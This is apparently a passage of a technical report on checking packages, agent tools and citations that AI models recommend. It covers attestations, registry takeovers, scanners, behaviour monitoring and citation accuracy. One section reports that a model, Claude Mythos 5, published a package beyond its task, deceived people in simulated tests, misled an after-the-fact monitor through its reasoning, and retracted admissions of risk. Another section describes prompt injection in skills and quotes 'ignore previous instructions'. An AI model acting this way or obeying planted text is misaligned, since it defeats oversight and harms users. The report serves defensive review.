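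The same approach works for web addresses. The reviewer looks for the domain on a website that the organisation is known to own, and uses WHOIS to check the domain's age. The padlock in a browser shows that the connection goes to the domain in the address bar, but not who controls that domain. A phishing site can get a padlock for its own domain.

| Evidence | What it shows | How an impostor could produce it |
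|---|---|---|
| Name under "Credits" | What the publisher wrote | Type in any name |
| Account under "Maintainers" | Which account has a role in the project | Open an account |
| Unverified GitHub link | What the publisher wrote | Paste in any address |
| Verified GitHub link | The package came from that repository | Upload from a repository of their own |
| Date of first upload | How long the package has been on PyPI | Register the name early, or take over an old package |
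| Install instructions on the genuine project's site | The project endorses the package | Break into the project or its site |

### What a signature proves

Trusted publishing lets a project upload releases from an automated build service, such as GitHub Actions, without a stored password. The service can attach an *attestation*, a signed statement about where the files came from, which PyPI has accepted since 2024. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes how the signing works:

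1. The build service gives the project's workflow (its automated build script) a token that identifies the repository.
2. The workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to a certificate authority called Fulcio.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the repository.
4. The workflow signs the package with the private key, which it can then throw away.

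Public logs record both the certificate and the signature, and PyPI treats an attestation as verified only with proof that it appears in those logs. This makes it hard for Fulcio to issue a false certificate unnoticed.

A valid attestation shows that whoever built the package had access to the named repository and that nobody has altered the files since. According to PyPI's documentation, an attestation shows "where a PyPI package came from, but not whether you should trust it". Someone who publishes malware from their own repository also gets a valid attestation.

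npm's version, which it calls *provenance*, links a package to its public source code and build instructions. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that it does not guarantee the absence of malicious code. The software company Harness describes malicious npm releases that had valid provenance because the projects' own authorised build systems had produced them. Attestations can still help after an attack. When attackers compromised the Ultralytics project on PyPI, its attestations let investigators trace what had happened, according to Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

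Attestations are also useful for comparing releases. If every earlier version of a package came from one repository and the newest comes from another, or has no attestation, control of the project may have changed hands. The reason may be innocent, such as a move to a new organisation, but the reviewer should find out what it is before approving the new version. In July, PyPI (2026) announced plans for a Security tab that would flag missing or changed provenance. If a package has never had attestations, their absence is weak evidence about the publisher, because they are voluntary and work only with certain build services.

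### A detector that relies on two details

*Names Can Hurt* describes a two-layer detector meant to automate the identity check. The first layer looks up each name on PyPI and flags it as hallucinated if it has no entry. If it has one, the second layer, a classifier, uses ten features to estimate whether the package is suspicious. Eight of these describe the name, including its length, its similarity to 15,000 popular names, and whether it contains words such as "super" or "magic". The other two are the number of maintainers and whether the package's details include a GitHub link. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 400 simple decision trees.

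The two researchers wrote 300 coding requests and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. When its answers kept being flagged, the larger Llama 3.3 70B was used instead. In the end, 228 of the 300 requests produced code without a flagged package. Of the 179 flags, 90 were for names that existed on PyPI, which suggests that an existence check alone would miss about half of the bad recommendations.

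That conclusion is doubtful, because many of the 90 flags may have been false alarms. Programmers correctly write "PIL" when they import the image package Pillow, and the name pil accounts for 36 of the flags. Another 18 are for faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage, which are also the import names of real packages. The detector has a table of such names but consults it only if PyPI has no entry for the name, so that it doesn't approve an alias an attacker has registered. This rule is right for install commands, but the detector can flag a correct import statement once someone registers the alias.

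The published counts don't separate imports from install commands. If all 54 of these flags came from correct imports, only 36 of the remaining 125 (29%) would be for names on PyPI. Some of those 36 may be legitimate too, since the researchers did not check every name. Churilov's method, which treats import names and install names separately, would have avoided most of this uncertainty.

The same problem affects the finding that the larger model failed on 71 of the 85 requests passed to it. The paper attributes these failures to two models from one family inventing the same names, and it gives examples. But if the detector wrongly flags a correct import, it will do so whichever model wrote it.

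Of the ten features, the number of maintainers provides 57.6% of the classifier's signal and the GitHub link another 24.5%, about 82% together. The researchers therefore tried a simple rule that flags a package only if it has no listed maintainer and no GitHub link. The rule averaged an F1 score of 0.99, and the random forest classifier averaged 0.98. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

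These scores come from small tests, with only 2 to 12 hallucinated names for each model. A name that isn't on PyPI has no maintainers or links, so any such names in the tests were easy to catch. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the detector can distinguish a registered impostor from a genuine package.

An impostor needs only one of the two details to pass the simple rule, and can add a GitHub link by pasting in an address. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could fake the metadata but did not test this. The maintainer count was usually zero, according to the paper, because PyPI's public data did not reveal maintainers. That data now includes the accounts with a role in each project, according to pypiwrap's *PyPI Objects Reference*, which documents a tool for reading it. Publishing a package requires an account, so a correct count would be at least one for nearly every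 package, and the rule would approve almost everything on PyPI, including malware.

The researchers also expect the detector to flag some legitimate new packages for months, because they have no GitHub link in their details yet and their names are not among the 15,000 popular ones. A better detector would check whether PyPI has verified the link and whether the linked project names the package in return. An attacker could pass the first check with their own repository, but could not easily get someone else's project to name the package.

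### Listings that outsiders can take over

Agent tools often have one more layer to check, because many MCP registries store only a link to code hosted elsewhere. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Four of these registries (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) store only links, and 99% of their 52,539 listings led to public GitHub repositories.

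A registry can still link to a developer's GitHub account after the developer deletes it. Ninety days after the deletion, anyone can register the account's name and create a repository with the old name, and the registry's link will then lead to their code. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, 212 of them to accounts whose names seemed to be available.

The risk is harder to notice when an account has been renamed, because GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one and the link keeps working. But anyone can register the old account name, and if they create a repository with the same name as the original, the old link leads to that repository instead. Li and Gao found 304 listings with this weakness. In 139 cases, someone had also submitted a server of the same name under the new account, so a user could easily choose the vulnerable listing by mistake.

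These 516 listings are about 1% of those on the four registries. Some may lead to the same repository, since the registries overlap. Li and Gao inferred that a name was available if GitHub had no account under it, but they did not try to register any. Their figure is therefore a count of opportunities for attackers, and isn't evidence that attackers had used them.

The Russian Law Journal lost its domain in much the same way after the registration lapsed. An abandoned GitHub name is even easier to take because registering it is free.

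Before a takeover, an existence check will catch a deleted account, because the link returns an error. It won't catch a renamed account, because the link redirects to the new one. If the browser ends up at a different account from the one in the link, the reviewer should record the new address and stop using the old one. After a takeover, both kinds of link work and show the expected names. The best remaining clue is the date the GitHub account was opened, since a re-registered account will usually be newer than the listing that points to it. This can be more reliable than the equivalent date check on a domain, which failed for the fake Cithara journal.

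Sometimes an attacker can get into the genuine account. Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had mistakenly pasted into public setup examples on mcp.so, and five were still valid. Anyone who found a valid token could have changed the developer's real code, and every identity check would still have passed.

Similar names are also common. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages that shared a base name and differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In about four-fifths of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers probably meant no harm, but a reviewer can't tell from the form of the name which package is official.

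### What registries require before listing a tool

Li and Gao conclude that the six registries they studied had no effective vetting and let anyone publish a server. The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview and was not among the six, has stricter naming rules. A publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or a web domain, and the server's name must begin with a prefix based on that account or domain. The owner of the GitHub account alice can publish io.github.alice/weather-server, and the owner of example.com can publish names that start with com.example. To prove control of a domain, the publisher adds a record to the domain's DNS settings or places a file on the website.

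According to MCP Registry's *Package Types*, a tool's npm package must contain the name of the tool's registry listing. This lets the registry check automatically that the real project points back to the listing, because a stranger cannot add that name to somebody else's package.

For tools that run on a remote server, the registry verifies control of the name but not of the server's web address, according to its documentation on remote servers. A tool called com.example/weather can run on an unrelated domain, and several publishers can list the same server under their own names. A reviewer who recognises the name still has to check where the tool sends its data.

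Corgea's *MCP Registry*, a 2026 security notice, describes a fault that the package check has also had. It affected container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. If the service that stored an image refused to answer because of too many requests, the registry skipped the ownership check and accepted the listing. An attacker could therefore have listed somebody else's image as their own. The notice rates the severity as low, but anyone who builds an identity check can make the same mistake. As with an existence check, a failed lookup should put the recommendation on hold.

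Even when these checks work, they confirm only identity. The official MCP Registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its listings. Errico and colleagues warn that users may think somebody has vetted a listed tool, although listing involves no code review or malware scan. Abandoned accounts may also be a problem for the GitHub-based names. If someone re-registered the abandoned account alice, they could presumably publish new tools under alice's name.

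### When the model may have created the target

The checks so far treat the model and the publisher as separate parties, but a model that can publish a package could also recommend it. In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package itself, though it did not recommend it to a user. Anthropic thinks that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies scanning new uploads.

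Newer models seem less inclined to act this way. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results from simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

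If a model created a package in order to recommend it, the package could pass most identity checks without any false information. It would exist, a real account would maintain it, and a repository that the model had also created could give it a verified link and a valid attestation. These details would correctly show that the same party controlled the account and the repository, but not that the party was the model.

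Dates and activity logs are more helpful. The reviewer can check on PyPI when the package was first uploaded, and should ask for an explanation if that was after the model began its task. If the model works as an agent, the log of its actions should show whether it opened accounts or uploaded anything. Neither check would catch a package that another run of the model had published earlier, so for an unfamiliar package the reviewer also needs evidence from a source the model does not control, such as the genuine project's install instructions.

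Anthropic also measured how much the model's explanations misled the after-the-fact monitor that would have missed the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results.

Hiding the reasoning does not always help. In another incident, an internal research model was attacking a real company and wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. The monitor flagged that statement but none of the actions, so it would probably have missed the incident had the reasoning been hidden. A sensible rule is that a model's words can make a reviewer more suspicious but never less. This will cause some extra false alarms, because honest explanations sometimes account for odd behaviour.

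Questioning the model directly did not produce reliable answers either. Anthropic's researchers paused replays of the incident and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time.

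Other copies of Mythos 5 judged the same evidence much better when they saw the result of each action separately, without the history of the task. They classed 79% of the results as signs of a real system, while the model in the incident had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions. This suggests that a reviewer who wants a model's help with an identity check should give a fresh copy the registry's records without the first model's explanation. A fresh copy may still share the original's mistakes about which packages are genuine, so the reviewer should base the decision on the records.

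## Reading and testing the target itself

A package can come from its rightful publisher and still steal passwords, so the reviewer also has to examine what it contains. The reviewer can compare software with lists of known bad items, read its code, or run it somewhere it can do no damage. For a publication, the reviewer reads the passage that the citation relies on.

| Method | What it examines | What it can miss |
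|---|---|---|
| Lists of known bad items | Addresses and files that match a reported threat | Anything nobody has reported yet |
| Reading | Code, instructions and descriptions | Code the target downloads later, and harm that arises only in combination with other tools |
| Running in isolation | Files opened, programs started and connections made during the test | Anything the test does not trigger |

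Looking the target up in a list is the quickest check. Checking a link against a blocklist requires only its web address. For a file, the checker computes a hash and looks it up in a database of known malware. Changing one byte of the file changes its hash, so antivirus programs also search for signatures, which are patterns that recur in related malware. VirusTotal, a widely used service, combines results from about 70 antivirus engines and from services that rate domains and web addresses.

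Reading a target's code can reveal threats that nobody has reported. *Static analysis* means examining code without running it, for instance by searching for commands that read stored credentials or run downloaded files. A person or a language model can also compare a tool's description with what its code does. But if the code fetches more code from a website, the reader sees only the address.

Running a target in isolation is called *sandboxing*. The tester starts a disposable virtual machine or container, puts fake credentials in it, cuts it off from real systems, and records what the target does. The fake credentials matter because the scanner in the PyPI incident exposed real ones. Containers have flaws that a capable program can use to escape, so the machine running the container should hold nothing valuable either.

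With any of these methods, a target can show a checker something other than what its users get.

### Three scanners on the same skills

*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 public ClawHub skills, nearly all that existed on 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose projects include ClawHub, and for Nvidia, which makes one of the scanners.

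| Scanner | What it inspects | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, for known malware and bad addresses | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Code and text, for risky patterns | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| Nvidia's SkillSpector | Instructions and declared abilities, using fixed rules and a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, slightly more than half of the total. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468, or 0.69% of all the skills, were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues also measured the overlap between each pair of scanners by dividing the number of skills both flagged by the number at least one flagged. The highest overlap was 10.4%, between static analysis and SkillSpector.

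These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because SkillSpector flagged so many more skills than the others. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis did, the overlap between the two would have been only 13.5%. It flagged 3,511 of the 4,434 skills that static analysis flagged, or 79%. Of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 26,527.

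VirusTotal and static analysis are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Both flagged 586 of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, or 6.5%. Two unrelated scanners with the same flag rates would both have flagged about 344 by chance, so these two mostly find different things.

They differ because they inspect different layers of a skill. A password stealer hidden in a bundled program may match a known virus even if the skill's instructions look ordinary. Another skill may contain no program for an antivirus engine to match, but tell the agent in plain English to send files to an outside server. SkillSpector also warns about powerful capabilities that a skill discloses. It gave a score of 100 to granola, a skill that copies the user's meeting notes to local files using the login from their desktop app. ClawHub rated granola clean because it discloses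 this. None of the three scanners fully observes what a skill does when it runs.

The study can't show which scanner is most accurate, because its labels are not independent of the scanners. ClawHub's verdicts come from a language model (GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the skills) that receives the three scanners' results along with information about the skill's origin and moderation. It rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. Koc and colleagues do not assume these verdicts are correct. The overlap figures don't depend on the verdicts, but any comparison of a scanner with them is partly circular.

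Comparing how many malicious skills VirusTotal and SkillSpector flagged is especially misleading, because 192 of the 206 had no SkillSpector result. SkillSpector flagged all of the other 14, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206. Koc and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the two specialise in different threats, but the data don't show how many of the 192 SkillSpector would have flagged.

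Another 50 of the 206 had no flag from any scanner, so the model must have relied on the other information. A "malicious" verdict also doesn't always mean malware. ClawHub gave that verdict to a skill called browse, which advertises ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection and may harm website owners more than the person who installs it.

A reviewer who relied on VirusTotal or static analysis alone would miss about 90% of the skills that the other two scanners flag, and one who relied on SkillSpector alone would miss about 30%. But blocking every flagged skill would rule out more than half of ClawHub, so it makes more sense to respond according to which scanner raised the flag. A VirusTotal match should pause installation until someone has explained the match, even though most of the skills VirusTotal flagged did not get a malicious verdict. A SkillSpector warning is closer to a list of permissions,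 and the reviewer can check whether the skill needs each one for its stated purpose.

### Protecting a monitor from what it reads

A monitor built on a language model receives the target's text together with its own instructions, and it cannot always tell the two apart. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in the target, a technique called *prompt injection*. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to report that the site is safe. In the ClawHub data, static analysis found text of this kind in 433 skills. One of them, agent-tinman, contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and also had a VirusTotal detection. ClawHub rated it suspicious, pending human review.

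Besides causing a wrong verdict, text planted in the target may cause the monitor to run commands or use credentials, if it has access to them. The monitor should therefore have no secrets and only the tools it needs to read the target. It should return only a verdict and the passages it is based on. Separate software can then act on the verdict.

These limits contain the damage but do not stop planted text from changing the verdict. Hash lookups and simple pattern searches don't follow instructions, so a match from either should be enough to hold an installation, whatever the language model's verdict. Text addressed to a scanner or reviewer should also count against the target, since legitimate software rarely needs any.

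### Watching what a tool does

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested how much a tool's behaviour shows beyond its description. They wrote 82 malicious modifications to 31 real MCP servers, imitating an attacker who had compromised the package. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then used the servers for tasks in fresh containers with fake credentials. A recording program logged the *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system's core, or kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

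In 52 of the 82 cases, the tool's name, description and input format stayed the same. The server still did its job, but it might also read a credential file or secretly log the user's requests. A reviewer would have had to read the code or watch the server run to find this.

King and colleagues compared a scanner that reads descriptions with four detectors that use behaviour. The test covered 1,871 sessions, including 731 in which the attack took effect.

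| Detector | Evidence it used | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | Tool descriptions | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, given 14 examples | Descriptions, conversation and system calls | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| TabPFN | Descriptions, conversation and system calls | 91.7% | 4.0% |
| XGBoost | Descriptions, conversation and system calls | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | System calls only | 98.1% | 2.6% |

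Qwen and Llama are language models, while TabPFN and XGBoost work on tables of numbers, such as how many files a session opened. Cisco's scanner flagged attacks no more often than harmless sessions, so its flags did not help distinguish the two in this test. Besides the 52 unchanged descriptions, it missed malicious instructions whose wording differed from its fixed patterns. The researchers had not turned on its optional language-model analysis, which might have caught some of those. Llama and the scanner together would have caught only one more of the 731 attacks than Llama alone.

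The behaviour results are probably better than a company would get in practice, partly because the trained detectors were tested on kinds of attack already in their training data. King and colleagues also tested them on attack families left out of training. Llama, using only system calls, averaged an AUROC of 0.92 on these. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

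But Llama's input included the network addresses each session contacted, and the simulated attacks sent stolen data to addresses reserved for testing, which real attackers would not use. When the researchers hid most addresses and temporary file names and retrained the model, its AUROC fell to 0.76. Hiding them also removed information a real detector could legitimately use, so the fair figure may lie between 0.76 and the original figure.

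The false alarm rates also depend on how the researchers labelled sessions in which a modified server never carried out its attack. They counted these sessions as harmless. When they counted them as malicious instead, the AUROC of seven detectors fell by 0.08 to 0.18. A tool that steals data only on its hundredth use, or only when it finds a cryptocurrency wallet, may pass a short test.

Some attacks leave almost no trace in system calls. For misleading references planted in documents the agent retrieved, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.70 from system calls and 0.91 from the descriptions and conversation. For servers that secretly copied data into a log, they averaged 0.98 from system calls and 0.59 from the text. Detectors that used both kinds of evidence scored at least 0.83 on each of the 12 types of attack in the study.

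A recording is also of little use unless the reviewer has a good idea of what normal activity looks like. King and colleagues adapted the default rules of Falco, a popular open-source monitoring tool, and at least one rule fired in every session, even the harmless ones. Falco's rules treat opening a command shell or reading certain system files as suspicious, which makes sense on a web server, but AI agents do these things routinely. A reviewer without a trained detector can still compare the recording with the tool's stated purpose and check for actions that don't fit it, such as a weather tool opening a file of login keys.

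### Tools that are harmful only together

An automatic reader can also look for possible problems in the code, which a person then tests by running it. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, did this with SCAN-MCP, a system that reads the code of MCP servers with help from a language model. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws in 10,121 servers. Analysts then used a sandbox to try to reproduce 150 of the reports, from a sample of 100 servers, and succeeded with 124 (83%). The test doesn't measure how many flaws the system missed.

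About 31% of the reports involved several tools on the same server. In one example, one tool runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as deleting files, and another writes text to a file. An attacker can use the second tool to write a blocked command into a script, then use the first to run it. Each tool looks reasonable to someone who reads only that tool's code. The analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 multi-tool reports they tested, and the final tool did not cause the harm without the earlier steps in any of the 19.

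These were flaws in legitimate servers, not planted malware, but they affect how an agent's owner should approve tools. Even if a file writer and a command runner each pass a separate test, approving both can still create this problem. It is safer to test all the tools the agent will have together.

### Whether a source supports the claim

For a publication, the equivalent test is to compare the cited passage with the sentence that relies on it. Researchers who study citation accuracy call that sentence a quotation, even if it paraphrases the source. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% were seriously wrong, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all.

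An early study they cite contains examples of both kinds. One paper claimed that short-term memory is intact in people with Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the condition. A less serious error was reporting "42 abscesses in 40 patients" as 42 patients.

The 46 studies vary so much that Baethge and Jergas calculate a new one could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Still, unsupported claims appear to be far more common than invented references. İlter found that 0.14% of references in surveys of language models were invented, compared with the 8.0% of medical quotations that were seriously wrong. That is more than a fiftyfold difference, although the fields and units differ.

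The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so people made nearly all of these errors without AI. The error rate did not improve over that time. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review by the same researchers, put the rate at 25.4%, but they have since changed how they count. Some studies report only how many references they checked. Because authors often cite the same reference more than once, the new review estimates the number of quotations in those studies. Counted this way, the older studies give 17.0%, almost the same as the new figure.

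### A citation that fails only the last check

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, give the example of a study that used three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies", and cited two works in that sentence. The passage that Liu and colleagues print for that sentence matches the abstract of Carlsen and Glenton (2011), *What about N?*, a study of how health researchers report the number of focus groups they hold.

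The citation would pass every earlier check because the paper exists, its DOI works, its authors are real, and it is about exactly the right subject. A reviewer who opened it would see that Carlsen and Glenton had looked at 220 papers, in which the number of focus groups ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5.

To test the citation, the reviewer first has to separate the claim that somebody recommends three groups, which needs a source, from the authors' own choice of three, which doesn't. The abstract describes what researchers did without recommending it, and three isn't even the typical number. It also gives the usual advice, which is to continue until new groups add nothing new rather than fix a number in advance.

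Carlsen and Glenton later wrote, "In no part of our study did we recommend specific sample sizes." They checked 205 articles that cited their paper and found that 50.7% presented its descriptive findings as recommendations. An author who copied the claim from one of those articles would have found many others that seemed to confirm it.

### Answers from AI models

AI models make similar errors when they cite sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises SourceCheckup, a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues automatically checked whether the sources cited by seven language models supported the models' medical answers. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

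The rates for whole answers are higher because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If each statement had a 30% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, only 34% of answers with three statements would pass. So a reviewer has to check each statement separately, and one good link isn't enough to approve an answer.

The same paper describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026) on a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage, so a well-placed citation is weak evidence that the model used the source.

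### Automatic checks of support

Language models can also do the checking, and they are good at catching a source on the wrong subject. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with about 2,750 citations from American court opinions and legal briefs. Verma changed some citations to point to unrelated cases and others to point to the wrong page of the right case. The models received the paragraph from the opinion or brief and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page.

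The 14 model set-ups caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | False alarms, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | False alarms, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
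| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

GPT-4o had good detection rates, but it also flagged half of the correct citations in briefs. Models typically missed wrong pages because those pages discussed the same topic as the claim. A checker could wrongly accept Carlsen and Glenton's paper for the same reason. When told to look for support on the cited page itself, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

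Some misses may not be real mistakes, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. Stronger models released since then may do better.

Liu and colleagues report much higher scores on VeriCite, a test set of 1,453 citations, of which 949 are wrong. Eight models compared each sentence with a passage from the source. In telling correct citations from wrong ones, they scored between 90% and 97% on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two groups. Their scores fell to between 47% and 60%, even with extended reasoning, when they had to name the type of error, such as a wrong number or an overgeneralisation.

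The high scores probably overstate how well the models would do on real papers. Researchers produced the errors deliberately, mostly by altering correct citations. In 431 of the 949, the passage contained no support for the claim, and models found this type easiest to recognise. Verma's wrong pages are harder because the subject stays the same. Classifying the errors is also partly a matter of opinion. Liu and colleagues classify the focus-group citation as too specific, but it would fit their category for claims without evidence at least as well. For a reviewer, recognising that a citation is wrong matters more than naming the type of error.

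In both tests, the models also received the relevant passage. A real checker usually starts with a whole paper and has to find the passage first. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) explains why this search often goes wrong when the checker uses the original sentence as the query. That sentence may combine several claims, describe the finding from a different angle than the source does, or include details the source was never meant to support. The paper proposes rewriting the sentence as a clear claim, then finding evidence for it in the source, and only then judging the citation. In the focus-group example, a search for "three focus groups to collect data" would find many passages about focus groups, while a search for a recommended number would soon show that there was none.

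A reviewer can make such a checker easier to supervise by requiring it to copy out the passage it relies on. A simple script can then confirm that the passage appears in the source, which rules out invented quotations. A person still needs to compare the passage with the claim, because a genuine passage can be on the right subject without supporting the claim. Comparing them takes much less time than reading the paper.

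Even a supported claim may not be a good basis for action. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose, which depends on the study's design, its age and the people it covered. If a parent asks about a dose for a child, a chatbot could accurately cite a small trial in healthy adults. Every check of the citation would pass, even though the trial is inadequate for the parent's purpose.

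## Keeping an approval valid when the target changes

These checks describe a target as it was when somebody examined it. Before anyone uses the target, its owner can publish a new version, an attacker can take over the owner's account, or a journal can retract the article. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

The npm package postmark-mcp is an example with well-documented dates. It was an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. The dates below come from Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) and OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

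| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September | An npm user called phanpak publishes version 1.0.0 |
| 17 September | Version 1.0.16 adds a line that sends a hidden copy of every email to an outside address, and version 1.0.18 keeps it |
| By 25 September | The package has disappeared from npm |
| 26 September | OSV lists version 1.0.16 as the first malicious one |

A reviewer who read all the code on 16 September would have found an ordinary email tool. A day or two later, the same install command fetched the version with the hidden copy. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, warns that a tool can work properly for months before it becomes malicious. The 15 earlier versions, which Koi stresses had worked flawlessly, were poor evidence of reliability because they all came out within about two days.

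An identity check would have stopped this package at the start, because Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the impostor had copied the code from the company's GitHub repository. The same check would not alert a reviewer when an attacker takes over a genuine package.

### Skills that change without an edit

The change to postmark-mcp came with a new version number, but skills that load outside content when they run can change without one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of all ClawHub skills loaded content this way, compared with 21% of the confirmed malicious ones.

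Those shares come to about 116 of the 3,984 skills, including 16 of the 76 malicious ones. About 14% of the skills that load outside content were confirmed as malicious, compared with about 1.6% of the others. Both percentages are minimums, because the researchers did not have time to check every flagged skill by hand. Loading outside content is a good reason to inspect a skill more closely, but two of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh also do it, and most of the malicious skills do not.

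A reviewer who opens a web address sees only what the server returned that day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to put everything a skill needs inside the skill and to leave updates to the marketplace.

A dependency, meaning another package the code needs, can cause the same problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by researchers at SafeDep, in which a skill's Python script named a package it needed without specifying a version. At the time of review, the package was harmless or did not exist. The attacker could later publish a malicious version without changing any of the skill's own files, and uv, the program that runs the script, would install it on the next run.

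A reviewer can see that the version number is missing and refuse to approve the skill until its author adds one. The paper calls this attack undetectable at review because no malicious code exists yet, but that is true only of the malware.

### Takeovers of trusted packages

Attackers also put malicious code into packages that have a genuine owner and many users, often by stealing a maintainer's login. In September 2025, an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into revealing a password and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together, these packages get more than 2 billion downloads a week, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The malicious code replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in browser apps that loaded it.

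On 31 March 2026, an attacker hijacked the account of a maintainer of axios, a library for sending web requests, and published two malicious releases. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), writing for the security company Datadog, explains that the releases added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, whose name imitates the genuine crypto-js. Installing plain-crypto-js gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

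| Package | Registry | Malicious version published | How long it stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | npm | August 2025 | About 4 hours |
| chalk, debug and others | npm | September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| postmark-mcp (an impostor) | npm | 17 September 2025 | Up to 8 days |
| LiteLLM | PyPI | March 2026 | About 3 hours |
| axios | npm | 31 March 2026 | About 3 hours |

The figure for Nx, a set of build tools, comes from Datadog Security Labs. The figure for LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, is the least certain because it comes from a post on a personal blog, *The rise of supply chain attacks* (asecurityengineer.netlify.app).

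A malicious release can do a lot of damage in a few hours. People download axios about 100 million times a week, which averages about 1.8 million downloads every three hours, though many of those would have been of older, safe versions. Google Cloud reports that its security team helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

More takeovers followed in 2026:

- In June, attackers added malicious code to 32 packages under Red Hat's official name on npm, as Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*, reports.
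- On 4 August, they took over keyv and eight related packages, according to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack*.
- A wave of self-spreading malware that month affected 2,225 versions of npm components, by the count in Sonatype's *A History of Software Supply Chain Attacks*.
- In November, compromised maintainer accounts published a malicious version of bee-js, according to Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026).

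Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes another case of malware with valid provenance, in ten versions of one package.

The short times in the table may also be too optimistic, because many people watch popular packages. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight less prominent npm packages in a campaign that began in August 2023 and only came to wide attention in October 2026.

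### Pinning one package

To pin an approved file *b*, the reviewer records its hash, *h* = *H*(*b*). The installer later accepts a file *b*′ only if

*H*(*b*′) = *h*.

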